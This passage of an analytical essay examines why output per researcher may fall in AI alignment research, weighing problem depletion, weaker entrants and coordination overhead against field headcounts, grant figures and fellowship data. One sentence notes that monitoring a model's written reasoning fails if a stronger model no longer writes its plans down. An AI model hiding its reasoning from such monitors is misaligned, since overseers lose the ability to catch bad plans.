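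The decomposition also implies that, with λ constant at 0.73, a cut to 20 people would raise the coordination factor from 0.69 to 0.83. Output per head would rise from 0.45 to 0.54 if the people who left were typical, and to 0.58 if they were all newcomers. If the funder makes the cut and output per head doesn't change, coordination overhead probably wasn't the cause of the 0.69 factor.

Small errors in the evidence change the estimated shares considerably. If entrants produce 0.65 of a veteran's output instead of 0.75, dilution's share rises to 38% and coordination's falls to 34%, which reverses their order. Coordination has the largest share in the table partly because it is the remainder, so it includes any errors in the other two factors and any unmeasured causes. The 0.80 for depletion also includes anything that holds back small groups as well as large ones, such as duplication between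 groups.

### Entry year, calendar year and experience

A researcher's experience on an agenda is the calendar year minus the year they joined, which complicates all the comparisons above. The effect of depletion varies with the calendar year, that of dilution with the year of entry, and that of learning or ageing with experience. None of these three numbers can change while the other two stay fixed.

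Suppose each researcher on an agenda produces 100 units in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 90 in 2024, regardless of when they joined. At least three explanations fit these figures exactly.

| Explanation | Effect of each later calendar year | Effect of each later year of entry | Effect of each extra year of experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems are running out | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Entrants are getting weaker and everyone fades with time | 0 | −5 | −5 |
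| Problems are running out fast, but entrants are improving and people learn | −10 | +5 | +5 |

More data of the same kind can't distinguish the three explanations, because they make the same predictions for every researcher in every year. People usually choose the explanation in the top row because it is the simplest, which is reasonable but is still an assumption.

Hall, Mairesse and Turner (2005), in *Identifying Age, Cohort and Period Effects in Scientific Research Productivity*, showed how badly attempts to separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year can go wrong. They first simulated the publications of 465 physicists whose output depended only on birth year and calendar year. Average output still appeared to peak when the physicists were in their forties. They then estimated the age of peak productivity from real data on 465 French condensed-matter physicists from 1986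 to 1997, which required leaving one birth-year group out of the statistical model. The estimated peak was 37.9 years when they left out the 1948 group and 50.4 when they left out the 1952 group, and every version fitted the data equally well.

When Hall and colleagues followed each physicist individually, the estimated peak ranged from 0 to 100. Comparing people only with themselves, as a funder does when following the same veterans over time, removes differences between entry years but doesn't separate the effects of experience from those of calendar year.

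Information from outside the agenda can help separate the causes. Hall and colleagues describe Willard Rodgers's proposal to replace one of the three variables with a measurable factor that underlies it. Instead of the year of entry, a funder could use scores on a test that every entrant takes before joining. The Danish military's test happened to provide such scores for PhD students. Ekerdt and Wu had no similar measure for their American inventors, so they couldn't say whether later inventors were less able or only less experienced. A funder could also estimate the effect of experience from researchers in comparable agendas.

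### The burden of knowledge

Even with perfect figures on output, a funder could mistake something else for one of the three causes. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who compared research to fishing) argues that each generation of innovators has more to learn than the last. Innovators can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but both reduce what one person can contribute, and specialists need to work in teams.

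*As Science Evolves* expresses the problem as the share of the literature a person can know, Q/N, where Q is the number of papers they have time to learn and N is the number that exist. Someone who can learn 1,000 papers knows 10% of a literature of 10,000, but only 5% once it has grown to 20,000.

The burden of knowledge can be mistaken for any of the three causes. Newcomers take longer to produce anything even when they are as able as their predecessors, which looks like dilution. Specialists have to explain things to one another, which adds to coordination overhead. And because the burden grows with the stock of results, it keeps growing when research effort is frozen and doesn't shrink when effort is cut, as with depletion.

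The burden of learning earlier results should weigh less on veterans, who learned most of them as they appeared, than on entrants, whereas depletion affects both. Distinguishing the burden from dilution requires the entry test again. If entrants with the same scores as their predecessors take longer to produce their first results, ability isn't the reason. Part of the gap should close as they learn, but not all of it if they have also had to specialise. Telling the burden from depletion matters to funders because good textbooks and surveys can lighten the burden but wouldn't help an agenda that had run out of problems.

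### Crowded attention

A field can also produce good ideas that researchers don't have time to notice. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) describes two ways this could happen. Reviewers and readers with too many papers to read judge each one by how it relates to work they already know, so authors learn to stay close to that work. And when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete for attention before any one of them can spread. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where a single grain dropped on a settled pile can set off an avalanche, but grains poured quickly cause many small slides that interfere with each other, and none crosses the whole pile.

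The data cover 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7%, and the share going to the less cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%. The list of the 50 most cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 49% of them score above zero on the disruption index, but only 13% do at 100,000.

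In the supplement, Chu and Evans ask whether this comes from new people or from the size of the field. In electrical engineering, a tenfold rise in the number of papers makes the same author about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper in the top 0.1%. The field's current size matters 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author entered. This means veterans are affected too, so weaker entrants can't be the explanation.

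Crowded attention depends on the size of the field, not of the team, so a funder who compares small and large groups on one agenda won't detect it. In the invented decomposition it would be part of the 0.80 and look like depletion. If it made up all of the 0.80, good problems would be as plentiful as ever. But Chu and Evans can't rule out that fields settle on a fixed set of famous papers because the fields get older. They estimate that a tenfold rise in papers stabilises the list of most cited papers about as much as 15 years of ageing. Their evidence also comes almost entirely from citations, and the disruption scores have the problems already described. Effects this large appear only in fields with tens of thousands of papers a year, so an agenda with 40 people would be affected mainly if its papers had to compete for readers in a much larger field.

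### Scarce compute and supervisors

A shortage of a complementary input is the hardest of these rival explanations to distinguish from coordination overhead. Suppose output depends on people and compute, with an exponent of 0.735 on people and 0.265 on compute, so that doubling both doubles output. If the number of people quadruples and compute stays the same, output per head is multiplied by 4^(−0.265), or 0.69. This is the same factor that the decomposition assigned to coordination, even though this example includes no coordination losses.

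A hiring freeze or staff cut won't distinguish a compute shortage from coordination overhead. If the compute budget stays fixed, both stop getting worse when hiring stops and ease when people leave. To tell them apart, the funder has to change compute while keeping headcount fixed, for example by doubling the compute of some groups chosen by lottery. Their output would rise by about 20% (2^0.265 = 1.20) if compute were the constraint, and by little or nothing if coordination were.

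A shortage of supervisors is more likely to look like dilution. If each veteran can train two newcomers well but the agenda has three newcomers per veteran, some newcomers will get too little help and produce less than their ability allows. If newcomers with good supervision do as well as earlier newcomers did, that suggests a shortage of supervisors rather than dilution.

An easier approach, which doesn't require counting researchers' results, is to ask them what they lack. Bertolotti and colleagues asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and $68 for one hour less of administration.

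A funder could ask everyone working on an agenda similar questions about compute, supervision and meetings. If most would give up a lot of salary for compute and very little for fewer meetings, a shortage of compute is a better explanation than coordination costs. However, Bertolotti and colleagues warn that answers about hypothetical choices can be biased, and researchers who know the funder will act on their answers have a reason to exaggerate.

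### Measuring results

Every test so far requires the funder to count results in units that mean the same thing from year to year. Bertolotti and colleagues quote an older description of the scientific paper as "an elastic yardstick of scientific achievement" and find that publication measures can be negatively correlated with other measures of output.

Measures of technical progress have a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues point out that researchers infer software efficiency rather than observe it. An improvement may save far more computing on large problems than on small ones, and progress can be fast on a narrow benchmark and slow on a broad one. In an example they give from economics, one estimate puts Chinese productivity growth at 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another, based on a different national income series, puts it close to zero. Dividing these two growth rates by the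 same research effort would give very different estimates of returns.

Flaws in the records can look like depletion, as the long dispute over disruption shows. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. A team led by VUB, a university in Brussels, traced almost all of the decline to references missing from the databases. If a study's record lists no references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R in the disruption index are both zero and a single citation gives the study the maximum score of 1. Older records are more likely to have this fault, which makes old research look more disruptive than it was.

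Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) rejected the criticism in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, and *Nature* published both sides on the same day in August 2026. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the decline still appears in the critics' own dataset and statistical model. It also says that one in five works in that dataset is an editorial, obituary, book review or similar item rather than research. The two sides disagree about how to treat works without references, and neither side's account is enough to settle the question.

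A fault that varies with the year of publication does most damage to estimates of depletion, because a funder can detect depletion only by comparing results from different years. Longer reference lists, which Petersen and colleagues hold responsible for the index's fall, cause the same problem. Comparing entrants with veterans, or small groups with large ones, is safer because it can be done within a single year. To estimate depletion, a funder could ask experts to judge old and new results side by side, without dates where possible. The experts would then apply the same standard to both, but old results have had longer to prove useful, and experts who know the research agenda will recognise most of them even without dates.

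### What a funder can test

Grant records are enough for some of these tests. They usually contain names, dates, budgets and lists of publications, so a funder can follow the same researchers across successive grants and compare groups of different sizes. Past budget changes can be used in place of a deliberate freeze or cut, provided they had nothing to do with the agenda's prospects. The effect on output per head is informative if a donor ran out of money, but not if the funder cut the agenda because of disappointing results, since output tends to recover after an unlucky year whatever the funder does.

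Other tests are feasible if the funder prepares for them. Reviewers would have to score every applicant on the same exercise each year and keep rejected applicants' scores. Groups would need to report their headcount, compute and supervision hours in a standard form. A funder that already plans to distribute extra compute could do so by lottery at little extra expense.

Some of the data needed to tell the causes apart don't exist. Nobody knows how many problems an agenda has left, so depletion has to be inferred from what people find. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so there is no full record of them, and two groups that failed at the same problem will appear in the records as two unproductive groups. Nobody can observe what a researcher would have produced in the same year on a different agenda, which is what a funder would most like to know before moving them.

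## Which causes are at work in alignment research?

Nobody has measured the returns to alignment research, so we have to ask whether they are falling before we ask which cause is lowering them. There are rough figures for the effort but none for the results. The closest thing to a measure is the judgement of the field's largest philanthropic funder.

### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people (in full-time equivalents) do technical AI safety research and another 500 do non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical count covers 67 active organisations and includes people who test models for dangerous abilities or work on security, so it is wider than alignment research.

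A doubling in three years means growth of 26% a year, but some of that is because McAleese listed more organisations in 2025 than in 2022. A curve fitted to the newer data gives 21% a year, which is probably too low. The fit uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so it includes Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards and makes the early field look too large.

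McAleese guessed the size of each team from its website, LinkedIn and its published work. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new data had raised the figures for earlier years too, and inferred that the current count may be 50–100% too low. A reader who works on technical safety in academia objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of AI safety organisations, leaving out academics who do the same work without calling it AI safety. Some errors are overcounts. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

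If the count is too low by the same proportion every year, the growth rate and any trend in returns are unaffected. But if the missing people are mostly at AI companies, whose safety teams have grown quickly, effort has grown faster than McAleese estimates, and returns per person would be worse than they look.

Money has grown much faster than headcount. Jake Mendel's *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) gives figures for the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a wider total that also covers security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field).

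| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety team | $40 million | over $140 million | not given |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, a technical research organisation, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three.

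The technical team's grants rose 3.5-fold in a year when the field's headcount probably grew by about a quarter, so dollars are a poor stand-in for researcher-years. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget more for compute and to raise salaries to compete for staff. If a grantee pays the same researcher twice as much, results per dollar fall even though the research is going as well as before.

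### Has impact per dollar held steady?

Mendel reports that the technical team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants. According to Mendel, the team believes the spread of impact per dollar across its grants hardly changed, meaning the extra money went to excellent projects as well as marginal ones. If that is right, it is evidence against diminishing returns, because we would expect a funder that triples its spending to have to accept worse projects.

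Mendel gave no figures for the statement, which is based on the grantmakers' own judgement of grants they had chosen and appeared in a post recruiting more grantmakers. Many of the 2025 grants had little time to produce anything by November of that year, so the comparison must rest partly on forecasts of their results.

Even if the judgement is accurate, it may reflect a shortage of evaluators. Suppose a funder could support 300 projects, of which 60 are good, and each grantmaker has time to investigate 50 a year, chosen roughly at random. One grantmaker finds 10 good projects, three find 30 and six find all 60. Each grantmaker up to the sixth adds as much as the last, so impact per dollar doesn't change, but a seventh adds nothing. A team that grew from one grantmaker to three would therefore see constant returns to grantmaking, regardless of how much a tenth researcher adds to a research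 team of nine.

Grantmakers can also keep impact per dollar steady by funding different work. A colleague of Mendel's commented on the post that Mendel's knowledge of interpretability and theory had led to more and better grants in those areas, and that other areas of similar size were probably still neglected. If each new grantmaker opens a new area, average impact can hold steady while returns fall within every agenda the funder already supports.

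Coefficient Giving's staff say that evaluators are scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expects a new grantmaker on the AI teams to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the position stays unfilled, he says, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

Some readers doubted this. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why funding them should require scarce experts, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions with the help of temporary evaluators. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people and divided by about 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker, or about three ten-person organisations. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the count was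 unreliable, and that what matters is how many people could enter the field if someone funded them. Finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet takes far more time than renewing a grant.

In reply to Alexander, Muehlhauser says a good organisation's budget may go unfilled because the organisation could spend more money usefully, but with a lower return than Coefficient Giving requires. This describes diminishing returns inside an organisation. Muehlhauser also gives other reasons, such as organisations waiting in a queue for review, so we can't tell how common this one is.

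The statement about steady impact also dates from 2025, before the largest increase. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions save evaluators' time but may let weaker projects through. If impact per dollar fell in 2026, a funder would have to determine whether project selection or the research itself had become worse.

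One could look at AI models instead of grants. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models become more capable they also become more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Its graphs are "fake" because they depict the writer's intuitions. Steady improvement would count against a collapse in returns, but it can't show that returns are constant, because effort has grown too and a more capable model may follow instructions better for reasons unrelated to alignment research. Even if output per researcher stayed constant, the field could still fall behind the problem.

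### Have the easy problems gone?

The field is young, so it is less likely to have run out of easy problems altogether. If the number of technical researchers has doubled every three years and now stands at 600, the field's total so far is about 2,600 researcher-years of technical work (600 divided by the continuous growth rate, 0.231), half of it done in the last three years.

Output per researcher can fall even in a young field, however. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same benefit. A field that doubles in size every three years would then make the same progress in each three-year period with twice as many people, so output per researcher would halve each time even though progress looked steady from outside. Alignment research may be in this position, but nobody has the data to check.

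Researchers argue about whether the easy work has lasting value, as they did in the replies to Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026). Nguyen and Barnett, who work on AI safety but not on alignment, list only a few groups that work directly on aligning systems far more capable than people. They describe most other safety work, such as evaluating models and demonstrating their dangers, as indirect. One reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work and said they mostly make incremental improvements.

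Another commenter suggested a reason someone might leave that work out, but was unsure how far to accept it. The argument is that people who aim to align current systems will drift towards methods that don't scale, because today's easy gains come from techniques that work only on weak models. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning for bad plans works as long as the model needs to write its plans down, and a stronger model may not need to.

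This worry is about results going out of date. Suppose researchers find 20 working methods a year, and each year's new models make half of all methods useless. The stock of working methods is 20 after one year, 30 after two and 35 after three, and it never passes 40. The researchers are as productive as ever, and a funder who counts papers will see no decline. But after a few years, nearly all their effort goes into replacing methods that new models have broken. If new models broke only a tenth of the methods each year, the stock would grow towards 200.

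The opposite view is that better models give researchers better problems to work on. A commenter defending incremental work wrote that it naturally becomes more attractive as AI improves, because the problems of real systems get closer to the ones researchers worry about in the long run. The commenter also mentioned a belief that alignment will be easier to improve once researchers have better examples of misalignment to study. In the terms used earlier, this is replenishment, and it would make alignment unlike anatomy, where the number of organs is fixed.

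New models can break old methods and raise new questions at the same time, so the number of open problems is a poor measure of lasting progress. Researchers could learn more by testing how many methods published in, say, 2023 and 2024 still work on the newest models. The commenters argued mostly from history instead. One side pointed out that people canned food about 50 years before germ theory and built steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. The other side cited general relativity, which Einstein worked out mainly from theory. These examples are relevant to whether engineers need a theory before they can make progress, but not to how many easy problems remain.

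Agendas can also shrink without running out of problems. Another commenter says theoretical alignment is in a slump because people once expected human-level AI to require a deep understanding of intelligence, and it turned out to need mostly data and compute. McAleese counts about 8 people at active organisations devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, and about 120 at organisations classed as interpretability. The second figure is rough because it includes all 40 people counted at Anthropic. If researchers left agent foundations because it no longer seemed to apply, it could still have as many unsolved problems as ever.

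The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field's output is misleading for another reason. A newcomer who spends a few months on a hard problem may correctly conclude that they have no way into it and move to another kind of work, while one who spends those months on an easier problem may have something to show for it and get another grant. Over hundreds of people, this leaves a field that works mostly on problems where progress is visible, whether or not they matter. Output per researcher could then stay high because researchers avoid the problems that would lower it.

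Wentworth's argument is about which problems people choose, and depletion would strengthen the effect because fewer of the easy problems would be important. But the argument relies on Wentworth's view of which problems matter, which many researchers dispute. One reply compared it to many academics' mistaken dismissal of early language models as a distraction. Both sides have only arguments about depletion, because no one has published a count of results, a test of old methods or a comparison of veterans' output that would settle the question. The case for depletion is somewhat stronger for particular crowded agendas, such as the wave of interpretability work on sparse autoencoders (tools for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features), than for the field as a whole.

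### Are the newcomers weaker?

A field that doubles in a few years could easily recruit people less able than those it began with. In *The median researcher problem* (2024), Wentworth argues that this does more damage than the idea production function accounts for, because roughly median researchers, rather than the most competent ones, determine which ideas spread in a scientific field. If most people in a field don't understand statistics, for example, papers with bad statistics will spread even though the best researchers can see the errors. Wentworth concludes that a small community of unusually competent people can outperform a whole field.

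In the earlier example, a field expands from the top 0.1% of a pool of candidates to the top 1%, and the ability of its median researcher falls by about 30%, almost exactly as much as average ability does. Under ordinary dilution, the founders produce as much as before, and the larger field produces seven times as much in total. But if progress depended only on the median researcher, it would slow by 30% even though the field employed ten times as many people. This is an extreme version of Wentworth's claim, but it shows why someone who believes the claim would oppose rapid growth even if it were free.

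How much this matters depends on how evenly influence is spread. When an agenda grows from 10 people to 40, newcomers make up 75% of its members, so they decide what becomes popular if everyone has an equal say. If the original ten have 80% of the influence, because they run the groups and write the papers everyone reads, the growth changes little. Several readers raised this objection to Wentworth. One thought an 80/20 split was far more plausible than the median researcher deciding, and another thought the median lab head matters more than the median researcher.

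Wentworth's evidence comes from the replication crisis, in which many published findings, especially in psychology, failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. According to Wentworth, students in the fields that did badly have much lower average IQs than students in the fields that did well. Readers pointed out that the fields that did badly also study noisier things, and that the public is more eager for their answers. Others recalled researchers who knew their methods were poor but had no incentive to change them. If incentives were the problem, abler researchers would have behaved in much the same way. Nobody has tested Wentworth's claim on alignment research, so it remains an opinion in that field, supported by a disputed analogy.

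Wentworth thinks the hardest alignment problems need roughly the technical background of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and has also blamed student clubs for recruiting people without it. Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace argue the opposite. They want thousands of people working on the problem because any one of them might be a year away from the crucial insight. This is the heavy-tail argument from earlier, and it works only if newcomers don't take too much of the strongest researchers' time.

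*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of what organisations have published about hiring, finds a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them. Muehlhauser likewise says that Coefficient Giving can take on only so many early-career grantmakers before it needs more experienced managers. Both report a shortage of supervisors, which can be mistaken for a decline in the quality of entrants even when the newcomers are as able as their predecessors.

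The best data on newcomers come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with established ones for a few months. Each cohort has around 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If mentors spend four hours a week on each fellow, supervision takes an average of about 12% of their 40-hour week, below the 16% at which it began to lower a group's expected best result in the earlier example. But 100 mentors would be a large part of the senior staff in a field with 600 technical researchers, even allowing for mentors who work in policy and for McAleese's undercount.

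MATS supplies much of the field's growth. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes cohorts of around 100 fellows, several times a year, with more than 80% of alumni now working full-time in AI safety and security. Two cohorts a year would supply about 160 people, while a field of 600 growing by 21–26% a year adds 126 to 156. Some alumni were no doubt in the field already, and some replace people who leave. The 80% is probably too high if it comes from the programme's alumni survey, which MATS warns is voluntary and attracts its more successful alumni. Even so, a sharp fall in the quality of MATS fellows would soon be noticeable across the field.

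Applicants' chances of getting in have certainly fallen. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, which began in summer 2026. The share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, which doesn't fit the picture of a programme reaching further and further down. (It then drops to 8%, but the education figures for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%, so MATS may have recorded them differently.)

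A low acceptance rate alone proves little, because the extra applicants may have no chance of a place. Fellows' performance is better evidence. MATS (2026) analyzed its own admissions and found that mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth to the ninth cohort, while the share of fellows they rated as high quality stayed at around 25–35%.

These ratings show no sign of dilution, but they are a weak test of it. The number of applicants rose by only 9% between the sixth and ninth cohorts, and the large increase came with the tenth, which has no ratings yet. Mentors may also judge fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would hold steady even if ability fell. MATS found that mentors' scores on different qualities rise and fall together, as if each mentor formed a single overall impression.

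The same analysis shows how hard it is to choose fellows well. Application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. A timed programming test predicted who got in, but its scores were unrelated to mentors' later ratings. Part of the reason is that selection had already reduced the differences between fellows, leaving less for any score to explain. MATS nevertheless recommends relying on the test less or dropping it.

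Expanding a programme lowers average ability less when selection predicts ability poorly. Suppose that selection has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, and so explains 25% of its variation, and that ability varies as widely as in the earlier examples. If MATS had offered 240 places instead of 120 to its 2,210 applicants in 2026, the second 120 fellows would have been about 15% less able than the first, and average ability would have fallen by about 7%. Total output would have risen by 85%, provided that there were enough mentors. The true correlation is probably higher across all applicants than among the fellows, so average ability could have fallen somewhat more.

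Alignment research has data on only one of the three causes, dilution, and the data don't show it happening. They cover a single programme, so they leave out people who enter by other routes, including those who join AI companies directly. They also stop before the programme's largest intake and measure impressions formed over a few months.

### Do alignment researchers get in each other's way?

On coordination in alignment research, people usually cite Nate Soares's claim that researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. In Soares's experience, skilled newcomers with a vision of their own push in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early thinkers, have research programmes that don't help each other, and each later arrival has started yet another. Soares thinks assistants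 and operational support might double the speed of one such researcher. He says he has tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue the same direction, without success.

Soares illustrates the consequence with a deliberately crude model in which every vision succeeds after exactly 30 years of work, so adding visionaries doesn't bring the solution any closer. One reply instead assumed that each direction takes 30 years on average, with the breakthrough equally likely to come at any moment. The first of ten directions to succeed would then take three years on average, the same as if ten people had divided one 30-year project perfectly. Another reply suggested that each direction also needs a minimum amount of time. The last column of the table combines the two assumptions, giving each direction a minimum of 15 years plus a wait that averages another 15.

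| Directions pursued | Years to first success if each takes exactly 30 | If success can come at any moment | If 15 years are unavoidable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 16.5 |

If 15 years of the work must happen in sequence, going from one research direction to four saves more than 11 years, while going from four to ten saves little more than two. Adding directions saves less and less time, and the total can never fall below those 15 years. Both Soares's conclusion and the objection to it therefore depend on how much of alignment research must happen in sequence, which nobody knows.

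All three columns also assume that every direction would eventually work. Other replies said that most directions probably lead nowhere, and that researchers can't tell which ones will work until someone tries them. If each has a 10% chance of working, one direction gives a 10% chance of success however many people join it, while four give 34% and ten give 65%. In that case, new directions are worth having even though they don't speed one another up. Soares accepts part of this. He calls it healthy for a young field to explore widely and hopes that at least one person is onto something.

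Soares describes a different problem from coordination overhead. The newcomers in question are strong researchers who work on their own ideas, so they spend less time on one another than a team would. If the funder removed nine of ten independent visionaries, the remaining one would work no faster, whereas each person who leaves the team of 40 in the earlier example gives everyone else an extra hour a week. If each direction yields its own results, doubling the number of directions doubles the flow of results, so λ in the idea production function is 1. The failure to stack becomes a loss only when everyone needs a single result soon.

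Some readers thought the field's culture was partly to blame. Academic researchers usually have to build on earlier work to get published, but on the forums where much alignment theory appears, people get more attention for inventing their own concepts. One reader thought the field could have understood agency and predictive systems years sooner by building on existing neuroscience. If so, some new directions duplicate old ones under new names. This duplication would be a loss from having many researchers, and better communication could reduce it.

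Soares's evidence is his personal experience with a handful of theorists. It may not apply to teams that run experiments, where people can divide up the work of building tools, training models and analysing results. The size of these teams suggests that coordination overhead mostly wasn't a serious problem by 2025. More than half of the organisations on McAleese's technical list have five people or fewer, and only a handful have 30 or more. If each pair of colleagues spends an hour a week coordinating, a team of five loses 10% of its time. Grants of tens of millions of dollars will increase this overhead by funding larger teams. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity. At the same hour per pair, a team that grows from 10 people to 30 goes from losing 22% of its time to 72%, unless it splits into smaller groups.

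Many small organisations lose less time to meetings, but they run more risk of repeating each other's work. AI companies add to that risk when they keep their findings to themselves. One commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post wrote that people who make commercial models more honest learn a good deal about scalable oversight but don't publish it. Another said that the companies share much less than they used to, and that outside researchers often can't get access to the largest models, let alone train them. An outside group may therefore spend a year discovering something that a company's staff already know, without either side finding out. This is plausible, but the evidence is hearsay, and only the companies could say how often it happens.

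## Does moving money to another agenda help?

Moving money from a crowded agenda to a fresh one brings more results if the old agenda was running short of good problems or its teams had grown too large. If its newer researchers were less able, the move achieves little, because they will be no more able on the new agenda.

| Cause | Effect of moving money | Better remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem depletion | Helps if the new agenda has untouched problems of similar value | Often the move itself, or new instruments that open up more problems on the old agenda |
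| Talent dilution | Does nothing if both agendas hire from the same applicants, and helps a little if the new one draws on a different pool | Selection, pay and training |
| Coordination overhead | Helps, because it breaks up a large group | Smaller teams and shared tools, which also work on the old agenda |

### Moving half of a 40-person agenda

In the invented agenda that grew from 10 people to 40, the 40 people produce 18 results a year instead of 40. Comparisons between veterans, entrants and groups show that depletion multiplies output by 0.80, dilution by 0.8125 and coordination by 0.69.

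Suppose coordination losses grow in proportion to headcount above 10, so that a group of 10 loses nothing, a group of 20 loses 10% and a group of 40 loses 31%. If the funder splits a group of 40 into two groups of 20 on the same agenda, they produce 40 × 0.80 × 0.8125 × 0.897, or about 23.3 results a year. If one of those groups moves to a fresh agenda where results are worth as much, its output rises from 11.7 to 14.6 because its problems are no longer depleted, and the total rises to about 26.3. That is about 8 more results than the single group of 40 would produce, but 5.3 of them come from splitting the team, which the funder could have done without changing anyone's topic.

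The next table compares these moves with what would happen if a single cause explained the whole fall to 18.

| Cause of the fall | Two groups of 20 on the old agenda | One of the two groups moves | All 40 move as one group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depletion alone | 18 | 29 | 40 |
| Dilution alone | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Coordination alone | 32.7 | 32.7 | 18 |
| All three, as estimated | 23.3 | 26.3 | 22.5 |

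When all three causes apply, moving everyone to the new agenda as one team is slightly worse than splitting the team into groups and keeping them on the old agenda. Four groups of ten on the old agenda would produce 26.0, almost as much as moving half the staff.

The calculation puts five of the original ten researchers in each group, but this assumption hardly matters. The total is 26.0 if all ten stay and 26.5 if all ten move. The rule for coordination losses matters more. With a constant λ of 0.73 instead of a straight line, splitting the team yields 21.6 results and moving one group yields 24.3.

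The calculation also assumes that two groups on the same agenda don't repeat each other's work. If the whole factor of 0.69 came from duplication across the agenda, splitting the team would achieve nothing unless the groups divided up the problems. Moving one group to another agenda would still yield 26.3, because the two groups would be working on different problems.

The assumption that matters most is that a result on the new agenda is worth as much as one on the old. If it is worth half as much, moving a group yields the equivalent of 19.0 results, which is worse than splitting the team. If it is worth twice as much, the move yields 40.8. Moving beats splitting only when a new result is worth more than 80% of an old one, and funders can rarely compare two agendas that precisely. (A funder who dislikes risk may want to spread money anyway, whatever the returns.)

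The benefit of fresh problems is also temporary. The group that moves gains 2.9 results a year at first, but the gain shrinks as it uses up the easy problems on the new agenda.

### Hiring from a different pool

Moving money to another agenda improves the quality of researchers mainly through new hires, because existing staff bring the same abilities with them. An exception is a researcher who suits the new agenda better, such as a mediocre experimenter with a gift for theory.

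Suppose a funder hires the top 0.2% of machine-learning engineers by ability. If a second agenda can use mathematicians, and that pool is as large and as able, the funder can hire the top 0.1% of each pool instead. In the earlier model of ability, this makes the average researcher about 10% more able. If the funder were already hiring the top 10% of engineers, switching to the top 5% of each pool would raise average ability by about 16%.

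Those gains require mathematicians to be as good at alignment research as engineers of the same rank, and people who change field often struggle. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that PhD applicants who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Those who enrolled in a new discipline were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional publications or citations.

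The candidates whom admissions committees accepted did no better than their classmates. If the committees were rejecting good candidates out of prejudice, we would expect those they admitted to do better, because they had to meet a higher standard. The committees' caution may therefore be partly justified. A funder who hires mathematicians should probably expect to lose some of the 10% gain, at least while the new hires learn the field.

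### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

Researchers also have to agree to move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to persuade them, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it chooses and asks for applications. Myers used an algorithm to score how similar each of these requests was to a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

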